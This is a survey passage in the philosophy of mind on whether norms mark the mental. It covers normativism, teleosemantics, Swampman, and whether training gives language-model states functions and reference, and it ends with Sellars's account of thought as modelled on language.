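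This second reply makes it easier for a machine to count as following a norm. Training might cause a language model to write true sentences more often than false ones, and we could call that internalising a norm. But we could say the same of a well-adjusted thermostat, so we would still need to know how following a norm differs from merely behaving regularly because of past adjustments.

The view that norms give thoughts their content also faces a regress. If Ana can follow a rule only by intending to follow it, her intention must already have content. If that content also comes from following a rule, she needs another intention to follow that rule, and so on without end. Brandom tries to avoid the regress by starting with norms implicit in what people do.

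### Rationality as a condition of having beliefs

Davidson started instead from how we work out what someone thinks. *The Normativity of Intentionality* quotes his example of a person who is clearly convinced that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she then says something that sounds as if she also believes that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. Davidson says this because he thinks beliefs are largely identified by their logical relations to one another, not because people rarely contradict themselves. In his words, "change the relations, and you change the identity of the thought". To find any beliefs in someone, we therefore have to find a pattern that is mostly rational by our own standards, a requirement that doesn't apply when physicists study quarks.

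Davidson did not mean that we praise or blame people when we say what they believe. We can report that Max believes the poor deserve help without adding that this is noble of him. But this makes it less clear why Davidson's principle is normative. Glüer, Wikforss and others argue that it describes what beliefs are, not how anyone ought to think. Similarly, the definition of a triangle requires three sides, but this doesn't make it wrong for a figure to have four.

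Ralph Wedgwood holds that each concept and each kind of attitude is defined by principles of correctness and rationality. McPherson, in *Unnatural Normativity?*, sets out Wedgwood's argument. Someone with no disposition to use the concept *if* rationally would not have the concept, whereas someone with no irrational dispositions could still have it. Wedgwood also thinks of having a concept as an ability, and irrational dispositions don't seem to contribute to an ability. He concludes that rational dispositions alone determine which concepts a person has.

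He then argues that we can't describe these dispositions without using normative terms. Suppose Ana believes that it is raining and that if it is raining, the street is wet. Usually she should conclude that the street is wet. But if she looks out and sees a dry street, she should give up one of those two beliefs instead. A rational disposition is therefore a disposition to draw the conclusion unless something defeats the inference. "Defeats" is a normative word, because it means that she ought not to draw the conclusion.

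Wedgwood concedes that a very long description might list all the defeating conditions without using normative words. McHugh and Whiting point out that this might show only that the normative facts are reducible to other facts, just as water is reducible to H2O and is still real.

McPherson's counterexample is more troublesome. Wedgwood has to allow for people who reason badly, so he says that other dispositions can mask a rational one, much as packing material can mask a vase's fragility. McPherson imagines Aphrodite, who has the rational disposition for using "or", but whose other dispositions always mask it, so she uses "or" roughly as everyone else uses "and". On Wedgwood's theory she has the concept *or*, but it seems far more plausible that she doesn't. In *The normativity of the intentional*, Wedgwood judges many arguments for normativism unsuccessful and only sketches one that may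 succeed.

In *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, Zangwill (2009) holds that the essential norms are those between one attitude and another, and he does not appeal to truth. Seeming to see a dagger makes it rational, to some extent, to believe that there is a dagger, even for someone who knows they are hallucinating and so should not believe it all things considered. Wanting something makes it rational to intend it. On this view, a state is a desire partly because of which other attitudes it makes rational. Zangwill requires only that people be subject to these norms, so he can accept any amount of irrationality.

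### Two arguments from how we justify judgements

In *Against essential mental normativity again*, Steglich-Petersen defends two arguments he first published in 2008. Both rely on a principle he calls the Because Constraint, under which anyone who makes a normative judgement must be ready, if challenged, to support it with a non-normative one. If Joe says a car is good, he should be able to say what makes it good, such as its fuel-efficient engine.

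His first argument is that we don't accept this requirement when we say what people believe. We may cite Ana's umbrella as evidence that she believes it is raining, but the umbrella doesn't make it true that she does, just as a footprint on a beach doesn't make it true that someone walked there. Since we need not say what does make it true, the judgement that she believes it is raining isn't normative.

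The second argument starts from judgements that do seem normative, such as the judgement that Ana is being irrational. We can fully support that judgement by saying that she has two contradictory beliefs. So if normative judgements need non-normative support, saying what Ana believes must be non-normative.

Zangwill answers the first argument by distinguishing strong from weak normativism. On the strong version, which he used to hold, having a belief just is being subject to certain norms. On the weak version, a belief has some other nature, and the norms necessarily follow from it. So on the weak version, saying that Ana believes it is raining is not a normative judgement, although it has normative consequences.

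But this means that we can deduce how Ana ought to think from non-normative facts about her, which violates "Hume's law", the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". Zangwill accepts the principle for morality but denies it for rationality, because if someone is angry with a neighbour without believing that the neighbour has done anything wrong, we can deduce that they are irrational. Steglich-Petersen replies that the example may show instead that "irrational" isn't a normative word, just as, if all known ravens are black, we should check whether a white bird that looks like a raven is one. He notes that Niko Kolodny and John Broome both doubt that we have any reason to be rational as such. So this disagreement depends on whether calling people "irrational" criticises them or only classifies them, much as the earlier one depended on the meaning of "correct".

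Laurier (2011), in *Intentional Normativism Meets Normative Supervenience and the Because Constraint*, defends the view that saying what someone believes is a normative judgement. Steglich-Petersen reports him as replying that one normative judgement can support another. For example, the judgement that we ought to let in some fresh air supports the judgement that we ought to open the window. Similarly, saying that Ana has two contradictory beliefs might support the claim that she is irrational and still be a normative judgement. Steglich-Petersen answers that some cases need no further support, so the because constraint must already be satisfied. Laurier's best option is probably to deny this and say that we could still ask what makes it true that Ana has the contradictory beliefs.

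In his other paper, Laurier argues that most attempts to refute normativism have the wrong target. "If Ana ought to apologise, Joe is owed an apology" doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything, yet nobody could understand it without the concept of *ought*. Judgements about belief might also be normative because they involve a normative concept, even if they never imply that anyone ought to do anything. This version of normativism is easier to defend, but it is much weaker than Kripke's claim that Ana *should* answer 125.

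### Psychology without value judgements

Georges Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, takes normativism to imply that we can't determine whether someone thinks that fish sleep without judging how good or rational the person is. We can find out whether fish sleep without any such judgement, and he sees no reason why psychology should differ from the other natural sciences in this respect. He has also pointed out that people often fail to satisfy the norms that philosophers propose.

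Zangwill and Wedgwood can accept the point about failure. Zangwill requires only that believers be subject to norms, and Wedgwood requires only that they have rational dispositions, which fatigue or prejudice may mask. The point is a bigger problem for Davidson, because he requires people to be mostly rational, and whether they are is partly a question for psychologists.

Whether normativism commits psychologists to value judgements depends largely on what they do with the norms. A psychologist can record that a person has broken a rule of logic without caring about logic, just as an anthropologist can record that a guest has broken a rule of etiquette without thinking that anyone ought to follow it. If normativism requires no more than this, it is no threat to psychology. But then it may not be what Kripke meant, because the rule would help us describe Ana without implying that she ought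 to follow it.

### Pains and idle imaginings

Even if normativism about belief is true, normativity still looks like a poor mark of the whole mind. Nobody can criticise a baby's pain as incorrect or badly reasoned. Idle imaginings are not false if the world fails to match them, and desires are at best a disputed case.

Zangwill's account is broader than Boghossian's because he also counts the norms that a state generates for other attitudes. Imagining a dagger doesn't make it rational to believe that there is one, and he takes this to be essential to imagining. But toothaches and kettles don't make that belief rational either, so this feature can't distinguish what is mental from what isn't. He also mentions that if we suppose a claim and derive a contradiction from it, it is rational to reject the claim. Supposing therefore has a role in reasoning, but a daydream about the sea, which leads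 to no conclusion, seems not to have one.

The same idea might be extended to pain, though Zangwill's own thesis is about propositional attitudes. A pain in the ankle may make it rational for Ana to believe that she has sprained it. But this makes the pain a source of reasons for other states, not rational or irrational itself. If every source of reasons counts as mental, then so does a thermometer reading, which gives a doctor reason to believe that a patient has a fever. Zangwill could exclude the thermometer by requiring that the reasons belong to whoever has the state. But then we need to know who has mental states before we can apply the test.

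Normativity is at best a mark of belief and a few related attitudes, and only certain norms could serve as that mark. Companies are subject to tax law and chess moves to the rules of chess, but these norms don't make either of them mental.

### What follows for machines

If the normativists are right, correct answers don't show that a machine means or believes anything. A pocket calculator displays 125 for 68 + 57, but like Dennett's drinks machine, it is right or wrong only by its users' standards. To say that the calculator itself meant addition, Kripke's followers would have to find a norm that applies to it, not just one its owners apply to its display.

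Incorrect answers don't show that a machine has no beliefs, either. On Zangwill's view, a chatbot that believed both that Vienna is the capital of Austria and that Salzburg is the capital of Austria would be irrational but would still have beliefs. Only versions of the normative view that require a good deal of actual rationality, such as Davidson's, let a critic argue that chatbots are too irrational to think.

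Zangwill's weak normativism, however, can't be used to test whether a machine has beliefs. On this view, believers are subject to norms because they have beliefs, so we would have to know that a chatbot had beliefs before we could say that the norms of rationality apply to it.

On Wedgwood's version, we can look for dispositions to reason well. But suppose a language model draws the right conclusion from a short question and fails when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. It may have a rational disposition that the extra sentence masks, or it may have no such disposition and have learnt only to handle questions of a familiar form. People fail in similar ways, so we can't tell from a single failure which explanation is right. We would have to vary the questions and see whether the successes had anything in common beyond their wording.

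If Boghossian is right that belief is essentially subject to norms but meaning is not, a chatbot's sentences could mean what they do in English without putting the chatbot under any obligation. But anyone who said that the chatbot *believed* what it wrote would also be saying that it ought to believe only what is true, and would have to be prepared to treat its errors as its own.

If normativism is false, sceptics about machine minds can no longer argue that a machine has no beliefs because it has only dispositions and no disposition can supply a "should". On Papineau's view, a person's beliefs don't contain a "should" either. We can still say that a chatbot ought to give the right dose of a medicine, but the reason is that patients may be harmed if it doesn't.

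Even if normativism is false, it does not follow that any machine has beliefs. Those who reject Kripke's "should" still have to explain why 115 is a mistake and not just the answer that Ana, or the machine, happens to give. Papineau appeals to biological function, the job for which natural selection has designed our beliefs, but he denies that anything about what people ought to do follows from such a function.

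## Norms of function: hearts, evolved signals and trained networks

A heart that stops pumping has failed to perform its function, but hearts don't have minds, so biological function can be at most one ingredient in a mark of the mental. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that makes most use of biological function, holds that some parts of an animal have the function of carrying information about something else, and that these parts can misrepresent as well as break down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use the state.

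### What an organ is for

Ruth Millikan gave the best-known account of functions in a 1984 book. On her definition, an item has the proper function of producing an effect if it is a copy of earlier items that produced that effect, and it exists partly because they did. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their proper function, because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping. Items can have a function that they rarely perform. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, since sperm exist today because of the few that did.

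Millikan also allowed an item to derive a function from whatever produced it. A chameleon on a branch may take on a pattern of brown and green that no chameleon has had before. The mechanism that produced the pattern has the function of matching the skin to the surroundings, so the pattern is supposed to match that branch. Beliefs need derived functions too, since people constantly believe things that nobody has believed before.

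Norms of this kind avoid the regress that threatens some forms of normativism, because nobody has to follow them. *Norms of Intentionality* compares beliefs to maps. A map of Eugene, Oregon, ought to match the city, but the map doesn't follow a rule and can't be excused for its errors. Suppose a man draws a map of Eugene from memory, a planner draws a proposal for rebuilding parts of it, and the two drawings happen to be identical. Where they differ from the actual streets, only the map is wrong, because the drawings have different purposes and so are subject to different standards. A belief could likewise be subject to a standard that the believer never consults.

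### The frog's mistake

A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. Its visual system produces a brain state, S, which the mechanisms that aim the tongue and swallow the catch use. In Millikan's terms, the visual system is the producer of S and the feeding mechanisms are its consumer.

Millikan works out what S is about by looking at its consumer, the frog's feeding mechanisms. Natural selection kept these mechanisms because they nourished frogs, which they did only when there was something edible in front of the frog at the time of S. So S means roughly that there is food there. If someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog, it produces S and the frog swallows the pellet. S is false in this case, though nothing in the frog has broken down, and it would be false even if most of the small dark things in the pond were pellets. Millikan makes the same point about beavers,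 which slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Even if most slaps are false alarms, they mean danger, because the slaps that coincided with danger are the ones that saved beavers.

Karen Neander instead bases a state's meaning on the system that produces it. On her view, a sensory state is about whatever that system has the function of responding to by going into that state. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement, and it can't respond to nutritional value. S therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. The pellet is all of these, so the frog perceives it correctly even though it isn't nutritious. The frog would misrepresent if an injury or an electrode put it into S with nothing in front of it. Neander cites laboratory work in which toads snap at a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignore the same strip moving upright.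 This suggests that neuroscientists explain the toad's behavior by the shapes and movements it can detect, not by what is good for it.

The disagreement matters because both philosophers appeal to the same evolutionary history and get different contents from it. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to such theories is that functions seem too indeterminate to settle what a state is about. Haugeland's bird and its yellow butterflies raised the same difficulty. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that no available account, whether based on information or on function, picks out content as fine-grained as we assume thoughts to have. This may matter little for frogs, since a biologist can explain the snapping under either description. It matters more for people, because Ana can believe that salt dissolves in water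 without believing that it dissolves in H2O.

### A cow on a dark night

Function is supposed to solve the disjunction problem, which defeats simpler theories of what thoughts mean. On a simple causal theory, a thought means whatever causes it. Horses cause Joe to think HORSE, but one dark night a cow does too. The theory implies that his thought means "horse or cow on a dark night", so Joe was right. In Millière and Buckner's version, flies usually cause a certain brain state in a frog, but bees occasionally cause it too, so the state means FLY-OR-BEE and is never wrong. Salt can't err for a similar reason, since we can always redescribe its solubility to fit whatever it does.

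On a functional theory, Joe's ability to recognise horses persisted because it succeeded with horses, perhaps when adults praised him as a child for pointing one out. The cow triggered this ability, but cows are not the reason it persisted.

Jerry Fodor thought functions too indeterminate for this task and proposed asymmetric dependence instead. In the dark, Joe sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse and thinks HORSE. If horses stopped making him think HORSE, cows would stop too, but if he learnt to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still have that effect. On Fodor's account, the thought means horse because the cows' effect depends on the horses' and not the reverse. The test doesn't involve a creature's history, so it would apply to one that came into existence this morning. Critics reply that this leaves unexplained why the cows' effect depends on the horses'. If the reason is that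 Joe's thought already means horse, Fodor has assumed what he wanted to explain.

His test suggests that, in a model trained only on text, a state activated by the word "horse" is about the word rather than horses. Horses affect the state only through what people write, so if the word no longer activated it, most of the route from horses to the state would be gone. The word would still activate the state even if every horse died. Fodor faced a similar worry about people, who detect horses only through light and sound, and he answered that no single appearance is essential. A defender of language models could say that "mare", "Pferd" and a description of the animal may also activate the state, so no single word is essential either.

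### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. But it has no ancestors and has never learnt anything, so its brain states have no proper functions. On Millikan's theory, Swampman has no beliefs, and strictly speaking its heart isn't supposed to pump. Many people find this absurd. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, they hold that Swampman's states plainly have content and that any theory that denies this is mistaken. Their targets include the theories of Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander.

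The usual reply is that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are, like the chemical theory that water is H2O. Chemists don't give up that theory because someone can imagine a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. This shows that a theory need not fit every intuition, but Swampman is harder to dismiss than a strange liquid. Davidson's friends could predict everything it did by attributing his beliefs to it, and it would be odd if that attribution were true of Davidson and false of a creature that moved in the same way for the same physical reasons.

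Real animals raise a milder form of the problem. The first fish with a light-sensitive patch might use it to avoid shadows, but on a strict historical theory the patch has no function until later generations inherit it, because no earlier patch had helped a fish. Teleosemanticists can accept this. They can also allow that learning creates functions, so that a function can arise within one lifetime. Swampman would then begin to have contentful states soon after it began to learn.

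Neander called her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, not *The Mark of the Mental*. Its theory covers the content of sensory and perceptual states, and she did not claim that every mental state has such content, so pains and moods are not counterexamples. But it is still doubtful that everything with function-based content has a mind. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field and so lead them down, away from oxygen that would kill them. A bar magnet held above the water can send them up into that oxygen. If their magnets have the function of indicating where the safe water is, these bacteria have misrepresented its location. Anyone unwilling to say that the bacteria have minds has to require more for a mind than function-based content.

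In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Mark Okrent suggests that an animal has intentional states if it adapts flexibly to new conditions and can respond to its mistakes *as* mistakes by correcting them. He denies that plants and wasps have such states, although they pursue goals. He also contrasts hearts with lions. A healthy heart always acts to pump blood, but a healthy lion hunts buffalo only sometimes, so we explain her hunting by a desire that comes and goes. How she hunts depends on where she thinks the buffalo is.

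### How training could create functions

A function need not come from natural selection. *Norms of Intentionality* describes an imaginary society whose members wash with a certain substance to purify themselves before their gods. The custom lasts because the substance kills bacteria and fewer people fall ill. Killing bacteria is plausibly one of the custom's functions, although nobody intended it.

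Training a neural network may create functions in a comparable way. The network starts with random weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. An algorithm measures the prediction error against the token that did come next, works out how each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over a huge number of repetitions, patterns of activity that improve prediction grow stronger and others fade. The finished network has a given pattern partly because that pattern reduced errors in the past, and we explain why animals have hearts in much the same way.

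But training gradually changes a single network, whereas natural selection works on a population of animals that reproduce. Millikan's definition of function mentions copies, and nothing in the network literally copies itself. Philosophers who count learning as a kind of selection don't regard this as an obstacle. Their extension of the idea seems reasonable, since Millikan mentioned copies to explain how something can exist because of its past effects.

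Millière and Buckner describe how researchers can look for representations in a trained network, using grammatical number as an example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", even though "cabinet" is singular. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from the model's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries that information. Researchers then remove the information, and if the model starts producing the wrong verb forms, it was using that information.

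Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural", and resetting the activity to "singular" corrects the verb, that is good evidence that the model misrepresented the subject as plural. But Millière and Buckner point out that probing and intervening don't by themselves show that a state can be correct or incorrect. That also requires a theory of what the state is supposed to carry information about, which the model's training history may supply.

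### Words or the world

Grammatical number is a fact about language, and it is harder to establish whether anything in a language model is about things outside language, such as horses or Austria. Stevan Harnad raised the general difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese only ever gets from one unknown symbol to another. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) discuss the version that arises for networks, which process vectors. They first argued in a 2023 preprint of the paper that a model's internal states can be about the world even if it has only ever received text.

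People use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and sensory images and links between words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem concerns only *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. For this, they think the representation must carry information about the thing and must have acquired the function of doing so through a history of selection.

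They consider the first condition easy to meet. People write about the world because they live in it, so their texts carry information about it, and so do the states of a model trained on those texts. The connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium despite never having been near it.

A language model's function is difficult to identify. Its immediate task in early training is to predict tokens, and it can succeed or fail at this whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish this *proximate* function from *ultimate* functions that a model may serve by predicting tokens, such as describing things accurately. The same difficulty came up with the frog, whose brain state helps it catch small dark things and, by doing that, eat.

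Their main argument concerns the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a simplified example, judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones. The internal states that survive this training are those that help the model answer accurately. Since accuracy depends on how the world is, these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. They have that function even when they fail to perform it, as when the trained model still gets the capital of Austria wrong.

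One weakness of this argument is that the judges choose the answer they *believe* to be accurate. If most of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney" over "Canberra". Perhaps the surviving states have the function of tracking what the judges believe, and track the truth only where the judges know it. A defender could answer, in the way Millikan does about the frog, that developers keep using such judges because accurate answers are useful to people, so accuracy explains why the arrangement persists. The problem is smaller where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, for instance when a computer runs a model's code to check whether it works.

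Grindrod thought this later training too marginal to matter because models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. A simple animal can have states that are about its surroundings, while a very impressive system might have none. This is a good answer if the later training introduces a new standard, however little it improves the model's performance.

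They also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its internal states came to encode which squares hold its own pieces, which hold the opponent's and which are empty. When researchers altered a state so that a piece changed sides, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

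Othello is a favourable case, though, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board, so a network can work out the position from its text alone. No amount of text determines whether it is raining in Vienna today. Millière and Buckner add that, according to later research, Othello-GPT appears to rely on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than on one consistent model of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect text prediction to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

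If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, cameras and bodies matter less than many people suppose. CLIP is trained only to match pictures with captions, so its training doesn't clearly give it the function of representing what the pictures show. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Searle said that putting a computer in a robot would not give it understanding, and on this account it would not even change what the computer's states are about. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out newer robot models, whose training links what they perceive and do with whether they succeed. They also suggest that a network's training may give it contents that don't correspond to any human concept.

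The account faces a version of the Swampman case in which a network's random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The network would answer every question the same way as the trained model, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would be about nothing until it had some training of its own. So researchers need to know a network's history, and not just examine the network, to tell what its states are about. The developer of a language model usually has records of that history, but nobody has them for the frog.

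Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves successfully. If tuning gives a language model's states content, it may do the same for a sophisticated thermostat. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they don't infer a mind from content. They note that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding anything about them.

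### Whether the norms must be the system's own

Other critics want norms that belong to the system itself. A thermostat's wrong reading may leave its owner cold but doesn't harm the thermostat, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve. On this view, real norms arise from a living thing's need to keep itself going, and a trained network has no such need.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies three conditions for autonomous agency to language models. *Individuality* requires an agent to produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. *Normativity* requires its norms to come from what it needs to keep doing this. *Interactional asymmetry* requires it to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings, rather than merely being pushed around by them. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, since its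 metabolism builds its parts and its membrane, determines what is good for it, and powers its swimming.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the last. Answering a question leaves its weights unchanged, its goals come from people, and it responds only when prompted. Giving a model tools, a memory and a long task makes it less dependent on prompts, but it still doesn't build or maintain itself.

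Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, proposes a related requirement, "ontic grounding". A system meets it if its states are in direct causal contact with its environment and its errors affect whether the whole system persists or achieves its goals. A bacterium, for example, feeds on sugar and may die if it mistakes poison for food. Ishita allows that a machine could meet the requirement but thinks current language models do not, because a false statement does them no harm and leads at most to an adjustment of their weights.

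For Coelho Mollo and Millière, that adjustment is the process that gives the states their functions, so Ishita needs a reason why only consequences for the whole system count. The definition also includes achieving goals as an alternative to persisting. A thermostat that misreads the temperature fails to keep the room warm, so if keeping the room warm is the thermostat's goal, it comes close to being ontically grounded. Ishita could reply that the goal is the owner's, but then the definition relies on the distinction it was supposed to help us draw between a system's own goals and borrowed ones.

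Ishita supports the hypothesis with two kinds of failure. Models that learnt that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, and by 2024 their scores on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles had levelled off. The second point dated quickly. Barandiaran and Almendros report that rapid progress prompted a harder version of the puzzles in March 2025. People have a great deal at stake in staying alive and still struggle to recite the alphabet backwards, so even if both weaknesses had lasted, they could have had many causes.

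Barandiaran and Almendros take their conditions for agency from earlier work that began with what existing definitions share: "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". This definition doesn't specify where the goals come from, and a soldier who carries out someone else's plan is still an agent. The requirement that norms arise from self-maintenance is an addition. To show that we need a stricter notion of agency, they contrast reaching for a bicycle with being blown towards it by the wind. The example shows that not everything that happens to a system is an action, but a person may reach for a bicycle for reasons that have nothing to do with survival. They also concede that if thinking is computing with representations, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. Their verdict on language models therefore depends on a theory of mind that their opponents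 reject.

Okrent comes closer to an argument. An iron bar responds to damp air more reliably than a lion responds to buffalo, but Okrent argues that only the lion perceives anything, because only her responses serve a goal. It is less clear why the goal must be rooted in staying alive. Okrent holds that nothing acts for an end unless it mostly gets what it needs to live. Lions meet this condition, but it seems to exclude machines by definition.

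The best argument for self-maintenance may be that it deals with Swampman, though none of these three works makes this argument. An accidental duplicate of a bacterium would need food from its first moment, so some things would be good or bad for it whatever its history. But the approach has trouble with honeybees. The function of a bee's sting is to defend the hive, and stinging a mammal usually kills the bee. An evolutionary theory explains this easily, because stinging helped the bee's relatives to reproduce. A self-maintenance theory would have to treat the hive as the thing that maintains itself.

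It is also hard to derive what an animal's states are about from what matters to the animal. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that an animal may do well to have a predator detector that gives many false alarms, since a single missed predator can be fatal. And Ana can be wrong about how many people were in Parma at six this morning without coming to any harm. What is at stake for a system may explain why it cares whether it is right, but not what being right consists in. The demand that something be at stake for the system has some support as a condition on having interests, and perhaps on acting for oneself, but it is mostly an assumption as a condition on being about something.

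Norms of function and of survival also leave out the practice of giving and asking for reasons, which many philosophers consider central to thought. O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, separates the norms that natural selection produces from those that apply to people who take part in this practice. A frog's brain state can be false, but nobody can ask the frog to justify it. The judges who rank a chatbot's answers often prefer one because it gives better reasons, so training may select for states that help a model produce good reasons. Even so, the model may not hold its views for those reasons, just as the frog snaps at flies without knowing that they are nourishing.

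## Sellars: thought explained by the rules of language

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this practice of giving and asking for reasons its best-known name, "the logical space of reasons". In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he wrote that when we say someone knows something, we are not just describing the person's state but placing it in this space, where we credit the person with being able to justify what they say. Beisecker, in *Whither Normativity?* (2017), and Tortoreto also apply the idea to belief. If Ana believes that it is raining, other beliefs could support hers or count against it, and people may ask her to defend it.

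Sellars explained the meaning of speech by the rules for using words, and then explained the aboutness of thought on the model of speech. Searle and most other philosophers instead explain the aboutness of speech by the aboutness of the thoughts it expresses.

### What "und" means

Sellars thought that the statement that the German word "und" means *and* works by giving us an example from a language we already speak. In words that Tortoreto quotes, we should "rehearse in imagination the cluster of functions characteristic of 'and'", and take "und" to have the same functions in German. There is no object called *and*, so the statement can't be reporting a relation between a word and an object, as it seems to. It also conveys more than the fact that "und" and the English word "and" have the same meaning, because someone who knew neither language could learn that fact from a table of synonyms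 and still not know what either word meant.

Sellars invented dot quotes to make this explicit. Ordinary quotation marks pick out the English word "and". Dot quotes turn it into a common noun, •and•, which applies to any word in any language that does the job "and" does in English. The statement about "und" then becomes:

"und"s (in German) are •and•s

For Sellars, to say that the French word "et" means "and" is to say that "et"s, like English "and"s, are •and•s. The noun "•and•" applies to words by their role, just as "pawn" applies to a piece of wood or a bottle top as long as it has the pawn's role in a game of chess. "Are", which replaces "means", is a form of the copula, the verb that joins a subject to a description. Sellars insisted that "the copula is not a relation word", so on his analysis a statement about meaning classifies a word and does not relate it to anything.

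The role of "and" consists mostly of inferences. A speaker may infer either half of "It is raining and it is cold" from the whole, and the whole from the two halves. The role of "red" also includes a response to the world, since speakers should call a ripe tomato red when they see it in good light. Some sentences lead from language to action. If Ana says "I will now open the window", she should open it.

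Language is still connected to the world, even though meaning is not a relation between words and the world. As O'Shea explains, people who have learnt the rules for "red" tend to say it in front of red things, so the word and the things are causally correlated. But this correlation exists because people teach and enforce the rules, and we are not describing it when we say what "red" means.

For Sellars, a thought is an inner state with a role like that of a sentence. Ana's belief that it is raining is an •it is raining•, and so is the belief of a German speaker who would say "Es regnet". This suggests a new answer to how anyone can think about Eldorado. Ana's thought needs only the role that sentences about Eldorado have, such as supporting the conclusion that there is gold to be found, and it can have that role without standing in a relation to a place. Wittgenstein had treated expectation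 in a similar way. In a passage Tortoreto quotes, a man who expects a visitor walks up and down and looks at the clock, which is nothing like the visitor's coming through the door. The expectation is connected to the arrival because we use the same words to describe what he expects and what happens.

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars does not clearly explain the moves that are supposed to give words their meaning. For example, a meteorologist may infer from "It is raining" that the air pressure has fallen, while Joe infers only that he will get wet. They surely mean the same thing by "rain", so its meaning must depend on some inferences but not others. Sellars can say that two words need only have similar roles to fall under the same dot-quoted noun, but then he has to explain how similar those roles must be.

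### The myth of Jones

Sellars defended his view of thought with a story about imaginary ancestors of ours who can talk about trees, rain and one another's behaviour. They can draw conclusions, say what would happen if something else happened, and say what a word means and whether a statement is true. These people do think, as Tripodi points out in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, but they have no concept of a thought as something that goes on inside a person. Sellars called them Ryleans, after the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had explained talk about the mind largely by dispositions to behave.

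A genius called Jones then notices that his neighbours behave intelligently even when they are silent. On some mornings Ana looks at the sky, says "It's going to rain, so I'd better take my umbrella", and takes it. On others she looks at the sky and takes the umbrella without speaking. Jones proposes that on the silent mornings something happens inside her that resembles the talk, and that the same kind of inner episode causes the talk when she does speak. He calls these episodes thoughts.

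Jones models thought on speech, just as physicists modelled the molecules of a gas on bouncing balls. He carries over the role that a sentence plays. Ana's inner episode leads her to other thoughts and to her umbrella much as the sentence would, so Jones can say that the episode is about rain. He does not suppose that she has a hidden tongue in her head, any more than the physicists supposed that molecules had colours as balls do.

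At first Jones's neighbours apply the theory to themselves as they do to others. Joe sees that he has picked up an umbrella and infers that he must be thinking of rain. Jones then trains him, approving when Joe says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour bears this out, and correcting him when it doesn't. Eventually Joe can report his thoughts without observing his own behaviour.

The story is meant to show that we can have inner episodes, and a special way of knowing our own, even if we first learnt the concept of a thought from public speech. This goes against both the view that each of us learns what a thought is by looking inward and Ryle's reluctance to posit inner episodes. The story is not meant as history, and it does not imply that people had no thoughts before Jones, or that thoughts are any more a useful fiction than molecules are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia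 of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, the resulting theory is an early form of functionalism. But Beisecker notes that the functional roles are normative, so they concern what a person ought to infer or do as well as what causes what.

Sellars limited this account to thoughts. Jones proposes a separate theory of sense impressions, modelled on the coloured and shaped things that cause them rather than on sentences. A sensation of red is "of" red in a different sense from a thought of red. A role in language could therefore be at most a mark of thought, and Sellars doesn't have to find rules that govern sensations such as toothache.

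Tripodi restates the story as a conditional claim that people with certain resources would acquire the concept of a thought if they learnt a certain theory and had a certain training. Even if this is true, the conclusion depends on what we assume those people start with, which includes knowing what it is for a word to mean something. If nobody could understand that without the concept of a thought, Jones's neighbours would have had the concept before he proposed it.

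### The Chisholm letters

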